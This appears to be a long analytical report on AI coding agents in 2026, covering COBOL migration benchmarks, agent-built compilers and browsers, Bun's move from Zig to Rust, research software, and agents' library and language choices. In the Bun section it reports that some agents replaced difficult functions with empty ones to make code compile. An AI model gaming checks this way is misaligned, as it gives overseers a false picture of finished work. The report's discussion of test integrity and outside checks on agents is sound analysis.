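| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | 67.5% | 68.5% | $44.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% | 63.5% | 70.0% | $6.51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.06% | 60.1% | 39.9% | $112.10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.62% | 37.5% | 70.0% | $0.94 |
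| Grok 4.5 | 36.60% | 25.5% | 69.9% | $3.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026 | 17.31% | 10.8% | 36.8% | $1.61 |

Progress on the command-line programs has been very fast, but the scores measure the average share of tests passed, not the share of translated programs that work. A program that passes 210 of its 300 tests scores 70% but still gives the wrong result in 90 of them, and no bank could use it. Only Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced any of the programs, in 6 of the 120 migrations. GPT-6 Astra had a higher average but fully reproduced none. It passed at least half the tests in 89 migrations and at least 65% of them in 78. Vals AI's commentary still names GPT-6 Astra as the leader, so the count of full reproductions may leave out the two models that have since overtaken it.

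Nearly all models score about 70% on the COBOL programs, and none scores noticeably higher, even though their scores on the other programs differ enormously. The COBOL part therefore no longer separates strong models from mediocre ones. The models probably pass almost every test on seven of the ten COBOL programs and almost none on the other three, which may be much harder or have faulty tests. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised tests and different agent software, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

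OpenAI published better results for its own models on 19 October in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. In one test, a model has to build a database engine compatible with SQLite, a widely used small database, in each of 20 languages. Miranda (2026) gives the scores in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*.

| Building the database | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 languages | 26.8% | 87.4% |
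| In COBOL | 10.9% | 72.1% |
| In Fortran | 21.4% | 83.5% |

In OpenAI's other test, a model translates COBOL applications into C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. A translation counts only if it passes every hidden test and its output matches the original's byte for byte. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of cases with little reasoning and in 97.9% when it could reason for longer.

That is a stricter standard than Vals AI's, yet the same model scored only 70% on Vals AI's COBOL programs. OpenAI's programs may be easier. If three of Vals AI's ten programs are faulty, the two results agree fairly well, and current models can translate small COBOL programs almost perfectly. But the models did much worse on the command-line programs, so that conclusion may not hold for larger or more varied software.

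In all these tests, success means reproducing the old program's behaviour. One program in Legacy-Bench calculates charges for railway wagons. It must write its results in records of exactly 52 or 44 bytes, using EBCDIC, a character encoding that IBM introduced in the 1960s. An agent that chose a more convenient format would fail, and should, because other companies' programs depend on the old one. A perfect translation therefore removes the COBOL implementation but keeps the interface that people designed around it.

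### From benchmarks to working systems

A completed migration is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because an organisation that switches off its old system has to live with the mistakes and deal with parts of the mainframe that benchmarks simplify or leave out. Tchourakov and colleagues note that Legacy-Bench only approximates tasks that depend on IBM's job scheduling, transaction or database software.

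Large organisations can have working translations long before they finish migrating, as the IRS has with the Java version of its core tax software. An equally large project that began with the best models of October 2026 might well still be running both versions in late 2027, so it is too early to judge those models by completed migrations of that size.

The research firm Gartner forecasts that more than 70% of projects to move off mainframes begun in 2026 will fail to produce the intended benefits because their owners have overestimated what generative AI can do (Davison, 2026, *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail*). Gartner also predicts that by 2030 three quarters of the companies selling such projects will have changed their business or closed.

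A project can miss its intended benefits even if all the new code works. A company that expected to save $5 million a year but saves $2 million would presumably count as a miss, so the forecast doesn't mean that 70% of translations will fail. It is also unclear how much of the 70% Gartner would have expected without AI, since large software projects often disappointed their owners before AI was used. The forecast dates from June, before OpenAI reported its gains in COBOL. But better translation would not remove the difficulties with data, connected systems and testing, so the forecast could still be right.

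### Leaving the old system or keeping it

Alessandro Galimberti, the Gartner analyst whom Davison quotes, thinks many mainframe customers would do better to use AI to modernise their software in place. Agents can explain old programs to new staff, write missing documentation and fix bugs. They can now write a good deal of new COBOL too, as OpenAI's database test shows. All of this makes it cheaper for customers to stay on the mainframe.

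Changing a few lines is also much easier to verify than translating a whole program, which could introduce errors anywhere in it. If an agent updates one tax rate, the owner can run yesterday's accounts through the old and new versions. The results should differ only for accounts subject to that rate, and staff can examine any other differences as possible errors.

In April 2026 agents were better at maintaining old code than at migrating it. Across all the languages in Legacy-Bench, they succeeded at fixing bugs about twice as often as at adding features, and at adding features about twice as often as at translating programs. Fortran was an exception, because agents could read it better than they could write it. They translated it into C++ more successfully than they wrote new Fortran, so at the time AI was more useful to owners of Fortran software for moving off Fortran than for continuing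 to develop in it. OpenAI's October results suggest that the gap between maintenance and migration has narrowed.

Whether cheaper maintenance outweighs cheaper migration depends on the amounts. Suppose an old system costs $3 million a year to maintain, a new one would cost $1 million, and switching would cost $20 million. At 5% interest, saving $2 million a year is worth $15.4 million over ten years, so the company keeps the old system. If AI cuts the switching cost to $12 million, the same saving would justify the move. But if the company also uses AI for maintenance, and the yearly cost falls to $1.6 million for the old system and $0.6 million for the new one, the saving is worth only $7.7 million and the company still keeps the old system.

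| | Yearly saving from leaving | Value over ten years | Cost of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $2 million | $15.4 million | $20 million | Stay |
| AI for migration only | $2 million | $15.4 million | $12 million | Leave |
| AI for migration and maintenance | $1 million | $7.7 million | $12 million | Stay |

The company in the last row is right to stay, and it spends much less than before. It should leave only if the new system also offers something maintenance can't. If the new system let it sell services worth another $1 million a year, the total gain would be $15.4 million again, and leaving would be worthwhile.

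Fast progress in AI is also a reason to delay replacing old code. If the cost of replacing a system is likely to fall from $12 million to $9 million within a year, a company that would gain $2 million a year from the new system can expect to save $3 million by waiting and lose $2 million. It may face the same choice the following year and wait again. Waiting is less attractive if the staff who could check the replacement are about to retire.

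For the next few years, AI will probably keep more COBOL in use than it removes. An organisation can start using an agent to maintain its COBOL this month and check each change separately, while a migration takes years and brings most of its benefits at the end. The main exceptions are likely to be organisations with many batch jobs, which agents can translate and test most easily, and those that need new services their old systems can't support.

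Maintaining old code with AI can also make it easier to migrate later. While looking after a program, an agent produces dependency maps, written rules and tests that a migration team would need. An owner who keeps these up to date can stay on COBOL for another decade and then migrate for less than it would cost today.

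## Compilers, browsers and libraries rebuilt by AI agents

Agents that migrate COBOL programs mostly translate existing code. In several projects in 2026, developers gave agents larger jobs, such as writing a compiler or a web browser from scratch, or moving half a million lines of a widely used program to another language. The agents replaced a lot of code but kept nearly all the languages, file formats and commands that other software relies on.

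### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 Claude agents wrote one for C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software. The agents worked for two weeks in early 2026 without internet access, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust, a newer language that prevents many common memory errors.

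The compiler could build Linux for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one from GCC, the compiler usually used to build Linux.

GCC also helped the agents find their mistakes. When they began compiling the kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler do the rest. If the new compiler handles 100 files and the kernel fails because one of them is wrong, giving half of them back to GCC shows which half contains the bad file. Repeating this finds the file in at most seven steps. Each agent could search a different set of files.

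This method works only if files compiled by the two compilers work together in the same kernel. The new compiler had to follow GCC's conventions for how one piece of code calls another, because a different convention, even a better one, would have made the mixed kernel fail.

The compiler could not build every project, and its programs were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. New features often broke old ones. For the demonstration, Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. These were the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. An April description of the project on SourceForge lists an assembler and linker of its own.

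One of the remaining problems came from an old standard. PC processors still start in a 16-bit mode that dates from the 1970s, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The new compiler's output for this code was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler used GCC for that part. A better compiler could have met the limit, but the 16-bit mode would have remained because it is built into the processor.

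### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, announced a much larger experiment in January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said the number of agents peaked at about 2,000. Cursor's announcement mentions trillions of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but gives no cost.

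Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes a larger claim from Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who described a browser with three million lines of code and a "from-scratch" engine for displaying pages. Critics disputed that the browser worked and that it was new.

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor then fixed the build. Three days later Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got the browser running and opened Google's home page and his own blog. Both were readable, though some parts were misplaced or badly drawn.

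The Hacker News commenter nindalf pointed out that the project used html5ever and cssparser, two components of the browser engine Servo, and concluded that it was little more than Servo with extra steps. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen almost all the outside libraries themselves, because nobody had told them which parts to write on their own. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for other agents to finish writing one. Lin demonstrated the browser with JavaScript switched off.

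The agents wrote much of a browser engine and borrowed other important parts. Truell's "from scratch" was therefore an exaggeration, but nindalf's conclusion understates what the agents wrote. As Willison argues, a browser that merely wrapped an existing engine would not have had such obvious display errors.

Line count is a poor measure of what these projects achieve. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes, a developer, later built a rival to Cursor's browser in three days with a single agent. The rival displays web pages with 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with the 1.6 million that Willison gives for Cursor's. It uses no outside Rust libraries, although it relies on the operating system to draw text and images.

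Neither browser was a replacement for an established one. Lin never meant Cursor's for everyday use, and another Cursor engineer told Goldman (2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*) that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. But even as an experiment it had to follow human standards, because a browser built for a better page format would have had no pages to show. Its code repository included the official specifications for HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and the agents cited them in their comments.

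### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, such as on servers, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers decide when to free memory. Mistakes caused leaks and crashes, and Rust's compiler would have rejected many of those mistakes. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating its 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have taken three engineers a year, during which they could not have improved anything else.

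Sumner instead used about 64 Claude agents at a time. They finished in 11 days for around $165,000. Anthropic, where Sumner works, had bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

Sumner and Claude first settled, in a three-hour conversation, how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth fixed them. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and he had to change their instructions.

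Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could run on either the original or the Rust version. They make over a million checks, and Sumner merged the Rust version only after it had passed all of them on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

The Rust version of Bun fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Anthropic's Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Bun's general release was still a preview at that point, but software in daily use on many computers is much better evidence than a demonstration browser.

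### Research software

Scientists often depend on programs that a few academics wrote for one paper and had little time to maintain. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July 2026 OpenAI field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight attempts to use AI agents to improve such software.

| Software | What changed | How the developers judged the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
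| MHCflurry | New machine-learning framework | Predictions of released models | The same within small tolerances |
| rustar-aligner | STAR, a genetics program, rebuilt in Rust | STAR's own output | Over 99.8% agreement |
| RustQC | 15 quality-control tools combined in one | The old tools' output | Over 60 times faster on a large dataset |
| HelixForge | Redesigned for graphics processors | Mutations known in advance | Almost 60 times faster and more accurate |
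| bayesm | Statistical methods rewritten in Rust | The original's estimates | 2 to 20 times faster |
| hifiasm | Slow parts of the code optimised | Thresholds fixed in advance | 15% less time on human data |
| HI.SIM | Small optimisations | Identical output, byte for byte | 31% less time |
| cyvcf2 | Installation and release process modernised | Review by its maintainers | A modern build process |

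The developers wrote up their own projects after finishing them, and Li and colleagues did not repeat most of the measurements. The eight projects are therefore examples of what agents can do, but not a fair sample for judging how often agents succeed.

A rebuilt program can match the original on 99.8% of results and still leave many differences to check. STAR works out where short fragments of genetic material, called reads, belong in a genome. In a test on paired reads from yeast, its replacement gave a different result for 0.117% of them. At that rate, a human dataset of 186 million reads would contain about 218,000 differences. The developers had already needed to trace individual reads through both programs to get past 90% agreement.

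Plausible output did not guarantee that the code was correct either. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes an error in a new method for bayesm, where an agent had made the program use one divided by the intended value of a control setting. The researchers found another error in the same method only when they ran it on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers.

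Even a successful rewrite may not replace the original. One team rewrote FastQC, a quality-control program, in Rust and made it three times as fast, but FastQC's author declined to adopt the new version. The team then added its improvements to the original Java program, which became three times as fast too, so easy rewriting gave users a reason to stay with the old implementation.

Li and colleagues also worry that agents will make rival rewrites so easy to produce that users and expert reviewers will be split among them, leaving none tested well enough for real work. STAR had no active maintainer, so the developers gave its replacement to a consortium that could maintain it. The compiler expert Chris Lattner came to a similar view after reviewing Anthropic's compiler. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner argues that design and stewardship matter more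 when AI automates implementation.

### How tests preserve the interface

| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | About 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not given | About $165,000 |
| What the agents wrote | A new compiler | Much of a browser engine | Bun's Zig code again in Rust |
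| What they kept | C and GCC's conventions | Web standards and some existing libraries | Bun's commands and behaviour, and its C and C++ libraries |

An agent working alone for days needs a way to tell whether it is making progress. An established interface usually comes with a written specification, a set of tests and an older program that gives the right answer for any input. Willison calls existing test suites "the cheat code" for building a browser. An agent can change anything inside the program as long as the results stay the same. An agent that improved the interface would fail the tests, as with the railway charges in Legacy-Bench.

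One of Bun's tests shows how strict this can be. TOML is a configuration file format in which tables of settings can contain other tables. The test creates a TOML file with tables nested 25,000 deep and requires Bun to report an error instead of crashing. The old version ran short of stack, a limited area of memory, and reported the error. The Rust version used less of the stack, so it read the whole file without an error and failed the test.

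The test had turned a limit of the old program into required behaviour. Hardly anyone needs 25,000 levels of settings, but a program that can read them is arguably better than one that can't. Sumner does not explain how the team resolved the failure. Either the new program had to refuse a file it could read or someone had to change the test, and an agent told to make every test pass should not decide on its own to change one.

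Users can force a rewrite to keep quirks of the old code that the tests miss. Some text files use two bytes for each character, and the old Zig version of Bun ignored a leftover byte at the end of a damaged file of this kind. The Rust version crashed on such files, so the team made it ignore the leftover byte too.

Cheap rebuilding may also preserve features that nobody uses. Consultants used to advise against copying an old system feature by feature, and *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) cites a 2014 estimate that users ignored half the features. At a retreat in May, however, a specialist in such work told Fowler that the first step should now always be a faithful copy on a new platform, with improvements afterwards.

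Suppose a system has 200 features, half of them unused, and identifying the unused ones would cost $100,000. If rebuilding each feature costs $10,000, leaving out the unused half saves $1 million, which easily justifies the investigation. If agents can rebuild each feature for $500, the saving is only $50,000, so it is cheaper to copy everything. The company can still remove features later, but each one it keeps may gain new users in the meantime.

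### Agents that write their own tests

Agents would no longer need the old system if they could decide for themselves what a program should do and check that it works as intended. Among the research projects, HI.SIM, which simulates genetic data, came closest to this. After the first instruction, its agent wrote the tests and made the improvements with essentially no human help. The agent automated the checking, but its goal was still to produce output identical to the old program's.

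As in the overdraft example, agents that write both the code and the tests need an outside check. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises Matteo Vaccari's proposal that people keep control of a separate set of tests, written as readable examples that agents cannot easily alter. People could then approve a new interface without reading all the code behind it, though they would still have to decide what they wanted.

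Formal proof is stronger than testing because it shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input. But it can't reveal a rule that the specification leaves out.

Suppose an agent replaces a bank's program for sorting payments and proves that the new one always puts them in date order without losing any. The old program also happened to keep payments from the same day in order of arrival. A customer with an empty account receives $100 and pays an $80 bill later that day. If the new program lists the bill first, the next program calculates a negative balance and charges a fee. The proof is correct, but the specification left out the order of payments within a day. An agent could avoid the problem by proving that the two programs always give the same output, but then the old program would again define what counts as correct.

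Agents can do without the old system more easily when there is another way to find the right answer. HelixForge adds mutations to real genetic data so that scientists can test whether other programs detect them. The developers know which mutations they asked for, so they can measure the errors directly. HelixForge's average error in mutation frequency was 0.034, compared with 0.076 for the older tool, and it nearly eliminated a distortion the older tool introduced. A test for identical output would have required the agent to reproduce that distortion. Much business software has no such outside check. The correct bank fee, for example, is whatever the bank and its customers agreed.

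Agents have also built software with new interfaces. One of the research groups used them to write kuva, a new Rust library for drawing scientific charts, and checked it with automatic tests and by having people inspect the charts. In 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley had Claude write most of a new programming language called Cursed. Willison quotes Huntley's estimate of $14,000 for three versions of its compiler. These projects show that a new interface can be cheap to make, but they are not evidence that people will leave an established one for it. The $14,000 does not include teaching anyone the language or rewriting existing programs in it. Cursed also uses LLVM, an existing set of compiler tools, to produce programs for ordinary operating systems.

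Developers have more freedom inside a program, where they control both sides of an interface. The Zig version of Bun was a single unit, but Sumner had the agents split the Rust version into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster. RustQC reads a large data file once, instead of once for each of the 15 separate tools, and still produces the results that later steps expect.

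## The languages and tools that coding agents choose

Sumner had decided to move Bun to Rust before the agents wrote any of the Rust code. Many developers leave such decisions to the agent, asking it to add a login page or start a new project without naming a language or tool. The agent's habits then determine what the software depends on. If most agents share the same habits, they could lock in a technology without anyone having chosen it.

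### Python by default

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the results are historical, but they show how strong a model's preferences for particular libraries and languages can be.

In the first experiment, the models wrote Python programs for 525 tasks, each of which had a reference solution. The prompts required an external library, a package of ready-made code, but did not specify which one. For 305 tasks, the reference solution did not use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but the models used it in 192 of those tasks. This figure probably overstates how often any single model did so, because each task received 24 answers, three from each model, and one answer with NumPy may have been enough for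 the task to count.

Twist and colleagues also criticise the models for using only 32 to 39 different libraries each, but the reference solutions used only 34. Choices between competing libraries are better evidence of habit. The models used pandas, a 2010 library for working with tables of data, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a 2020 alternative whose GitHub following was growing twice as fast.

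In the second experiment, the models could choose the language. They wrote the initial code for five projects to which Python is poorly suited, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Each model answered 100 times per project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and none of the 4,000 answers used Rust.

Twist and colleagues then asked the same models which languages they would recommend for these projects. A model's top recommendation matched the language it had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Some models left Python off their lists but still wrote in it. The models therefore did not choose Python by weighing up the alternatives.

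### The training-data feedback loop

Models learn to program largely from public code, which has the most examples of popular languages and libraries. If agents then choose those languages and libraries, developers publish more code that uses them, and the next models train on that code. Twist and colleagues warn that this loop could entrench a few technologies and hide newer, better ones. The loop is a form of increasing returns to adoption, because each adopter adds examples that help the next agent.

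The loop raises a library's share of the code only if agents choose the library at a higher rate than its existing share. Suppose a library appears in 60% of the public code of its kind, and agents write as much new code between one model and the next as already existed. If they use the library 60% of the time, its share stays at 60%. If they always use it at a rate ten percentage points above its current share, they will use it 70% of the time at first, and its share will rise to 65%, then to 70% and 75% with the next two models.

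The models of 2025 used Python well beyond its share. They chose it for about 90% to 97% of tasks in general programming tests, although it only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024. Twist and colleagues suspect that AI companies favoured Python in assembling training data or in later training. If so, the companies can weaken the loop by training models differently.

### What Claude Code builds and what it buys

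For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code four small new projects: two web applications, a Python service and a command-line tool. Their requests, such as "add user authentication", covered 20 categories of tool but never named a specific tool. They phrased each request in five ways, repeated it three times and restored the project to its original state after every answer. This gave 810 answers per model. Claude then read the answers and recorded the main choice in each.

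Ong and Vikati published the study through their company, Amplifying, which sells this kind of research to companies that make developer tools, so it benefits if agents' choices seem important. In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* added two newer models. The table gives the share of choices in which the agent wrote its own code instead of using an existing product.

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
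|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caches, which keep recent results for reuse | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Error tracking and monitoring | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Signing in | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags, which turn features on and off | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

Over the same period, GitHub Actions, which runs tests automatically when developers change their code, rose from 94% of the choices in its category in the first study to 100% with Fable 5. Stripe, which processes card payments, rose from 91% to 100% in its category.

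The samples for individual categories are small. Fable 5's 57% for caches is 16 choices out of 28. If those choices were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the choices came from repeated requests in only two projects, so they were not fully independent. Stripe's 100% is 21 choices out of 21, but an agent with a 91% chance of choosing Stripe each time would also do so 21 times in a row about 15% of the time. The rise in self-written caches is more convincing because it continued through all five models.

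Another weakness is that Claude classified its own answers. Ong and Vikati checked 50 that it had classed as custom code and agreed with about 80% of the classifications, so the true shares of custom code may be somewhat lower. These errors matter less for the trend, unless newer models' answers are harder to classify.

### Do agents rebuild only the simple parts?

Amplifying explains these results by how hard each product is to rebuild. A feature flag can be one setting in a file, and a simple cache is a list whose entries expire, so a capable agent writes them itself. It still uses products that are hard to rebuild or have network effects. Stripe fits this explanation well, because writing code is not enough to give a shop its own connection to banks and card networks.

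Other results fit less well. Agents already wrote most feature flags themselves in the first study, and the share has not risen steadily since. Fable 5 also wrote its own sign-in system in 64% of cases, although a mistake there could expose every user's account. Some products kept first place with a smaller share. Shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons, menus and other components, fell from 90% to 52%, and the hosting service Vercel fell from 77% to 50%.

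In an example from Ong and Vikati, the agent recommends GitHub Actions because the project is already on GitHub. This resembles the technical interrelatedness that David saw between typewriters and typists. Network effects are not the obvious reason for GitHub Actions' success either.

The notes that Fable 5 left with its code suggest a better explanation. In 53 of its 163 custom builds, it named a product that could later replace its own code. For all 16 of its caches, it named Redis, a widely used program for storing data in memory, as the replacement once the application grew beyond a single process. In one sign-in system, Fable 5 explained that it had written a local version for the time being because the online service Supabase needed an account and keys that only a person could create.

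Agents therefore seem to write their own code when a small local version is good enough for now, and to use a product when the project needs something code alone can't provide. They choose Stripe even though it also requires an account, so having to sign up probably deters agents only when they can write a substitute. The test projects were nearly empty, which also favoured substitutes. A new application with one server may not need Redis, whereas an agent at a large company would often find it already installed.

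An agent that writes a component from scratch can still follow an existing standard. One of Fable 5's caches uses the commands "get", "set" and "delete", much like Redis, and Fable 5 kept the interface small so that a developer could switch to Redis later. All of Fable 5's custom code also used the languages that people had already chosen for the projects. Amplifying's studies therefore cannot show whether newer agents still prefer Python when they can choose the language.

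### How quickly the defaults change

A strong feedback loop should favour older tools, which have had more time to accumulate public code, but Ong and Vikati found exceptions. Prisma, from 2019, and Drizzle, from 2022, both connect programs to databases. In one of the web applications, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time.

Ong and Vikati attribute such changes to more recent training data, but Amplifying's later study lists the same training data cutoff, August 2025, for both models. A change in later training or in general ability is therefore a more plausible explanation. The newer tool did not have to overtake the older one in public code before agents came to favor it.

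An agent's maker also affects what it chooses. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 12 categories. Their most common choice was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. But Codex chose Statsig, a feature-flag product that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of 75 answers, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Anthropic's Bun in 63% of 30 answers, against 13% for Codex.

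Amplifying does not claim that ownership caused these differences. There is reason to doubt that it did in Bun's case, because the training data for Opus 4.6, the model Amplifying tested, ended four months before Anthropic bought Bun. Dots, OpenAI's personal agent, is a clearer case, because Amplifying found that it builds applications on OpenAI's own platform by default. Another Amplifying study found that asking the same questions in Chinese and English led to different choices of tools.

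Agents' habits are thus strong at any one time but can change quickly, because a new model changes the habits of every agent that runs on it. This makes it easier for new projects to avoid an old tool, but it doesn't move existing programs off that tool. It also gives a few AI companies a lot of influence over which tools become standard.

### Languages that models have rarely seen

An agent that prefers Python may still be able to use other languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with five languages that programmers invented mainly as puzzles or jokes. For example, Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

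Five leading models tried to solve 80 short problems in each unfamiliar language. They solved between 0% and 11.2%, depending on the model, the language and the method. The best models solved all 80 of the same problems in Python or JavaScript, which is a fairer comparison than the 85% to 95% that leading models score on two standard programming tests. Showing the models three solved examples in the unfamiliar language raised the share they solved by less than one percentage point on average.

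The models faced other difficulties besides a lack of training examples. Brainfuck has no variables and no command for multiplication, so even a person who knew it well would work slowly. Some of the tests let the models see the results of running their programs and try again up to five times, but the models could not write other programs to help them.

In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) removed that restriction in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages, with a short guide to each language, a command line and unlimited trial runs. An agent could submit up to three programs per problem and solved the problem only if one program passed all six hidden tests.

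| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

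In the earlier study, GPT-5.4 at the same setting solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems and none of those in Whitespace, a language written only with spaces, tabs and line breaks. The model was the same, so the improvement must have come from the tools and the extra attempts.

### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The two strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. They wrote Python programs that generated it, a method known as metaprogramming.

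A very small generator shows how this works. Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255 and starts at 0. The command "+" adds one to the current cell, "-" subtracts one, and "." prints the character with that number. The letters A, B and C have the numbers 65, 66 and 67. To print "CAB", a program needs 67 plus signs and a full stop, then two minus signs and a full stop, then one plus sign and a full stop. This Python program works out the right number of signs for any English word:

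```python
def brainfuck_for(text):
    code = ""
    current = 0
    for letter in text:
        change = ord(letter) - current
        code += "+" * change + "-" * -change + "."
        current = ord(letter)
    return code

print(brainfuck_for("CAB"))
```

For each letter, the Python program uses "ord" to look up the letter's number and calculates how far it is from the number already in the cell. It then writes that many plus signs if the new number is higher, or minus signs if it is lower. The result for "CAB" is 73 characters of Brainfuck. To print another word, the agent changes one word of the Python instead of counting signs.

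The advantage grows with longer programs. To add the number in cell 3 to the one in cell 0, a Brainfuck program that starts at cell 0 needs ">>>[-<<<+>>>]". The arrows move between cells, and the brackets repeat the code inside them until cell 3 reaches zero. If the agent later moves the number to cell 5, it has to correct every group of arrows. With a generator, it can write something like "add(5, 0)" and let Python produce the arrows.

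Opus 4.6 changed to this method during the fourth problem, adding two whole numbers, after its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Such problems are difficult partly because a cell can't hold a number above 255. A program has to store larger numbers digit by digit and carry between the digits, as people do on paper. Opus 4.6 wrote a Python generator that handled this, and the resulting program of 24,500 characters passed every test. The model then reused the generator for later problems.

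To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned them. Out of 80 Brainfuck problems, the number Opus 4.6 solved fell from 64 to 27, and the number GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29. The ban also removed the agents' command line, so losing its other uses may explain some of the drop. Using Python in particular mattered much less than using a familiar language. With generators in JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With generators in Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

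### Passing the method to weaker agents

Sharma and colleagues next tried to teach the method to three weaker agents. They first gave the agents written advice, based on Opus 4.6's work, to build a generator, keep track of the cells and test their programs. They then added working helper code for common steps, such as copying a number or printing it in decimal, but no solutions to the problems.

| Agent and language | Solved alone | With advice | With advice and helper code |
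|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 of 80 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the method once they had its code, but could not reliably write that code from a description. Haiku 4.5 could not use the method with either the code or the description.

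Agents may need less retraining to use an unfamiliar language, because a strong agent can work out how to use it once and save what it builds as files that other capable agents can copy. The designers of a new language could therefore supply helper code with it instead of waiting years for public examples to accumulate.

The experiment is weaker evidence that agents would abandon the languages they know. The agents did most of their planning and debugging in Python, then used the Python generator to produce the Brainfuck code. If agents treat other unfamiliar languages the same way, a new language could spread without displacing Python.

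GPT-5.4 already scores so close to perfect on these problems that they can't reveal much further progress by the best models. OpenAI's database test, which included COBOL and Fortran, is more informative about practical languages. The large gains on that test suggest that having few training examples is much less of a barrier than it was in early 2026, at least for languages that people have used for serious work.

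### Languages designed for AI agents

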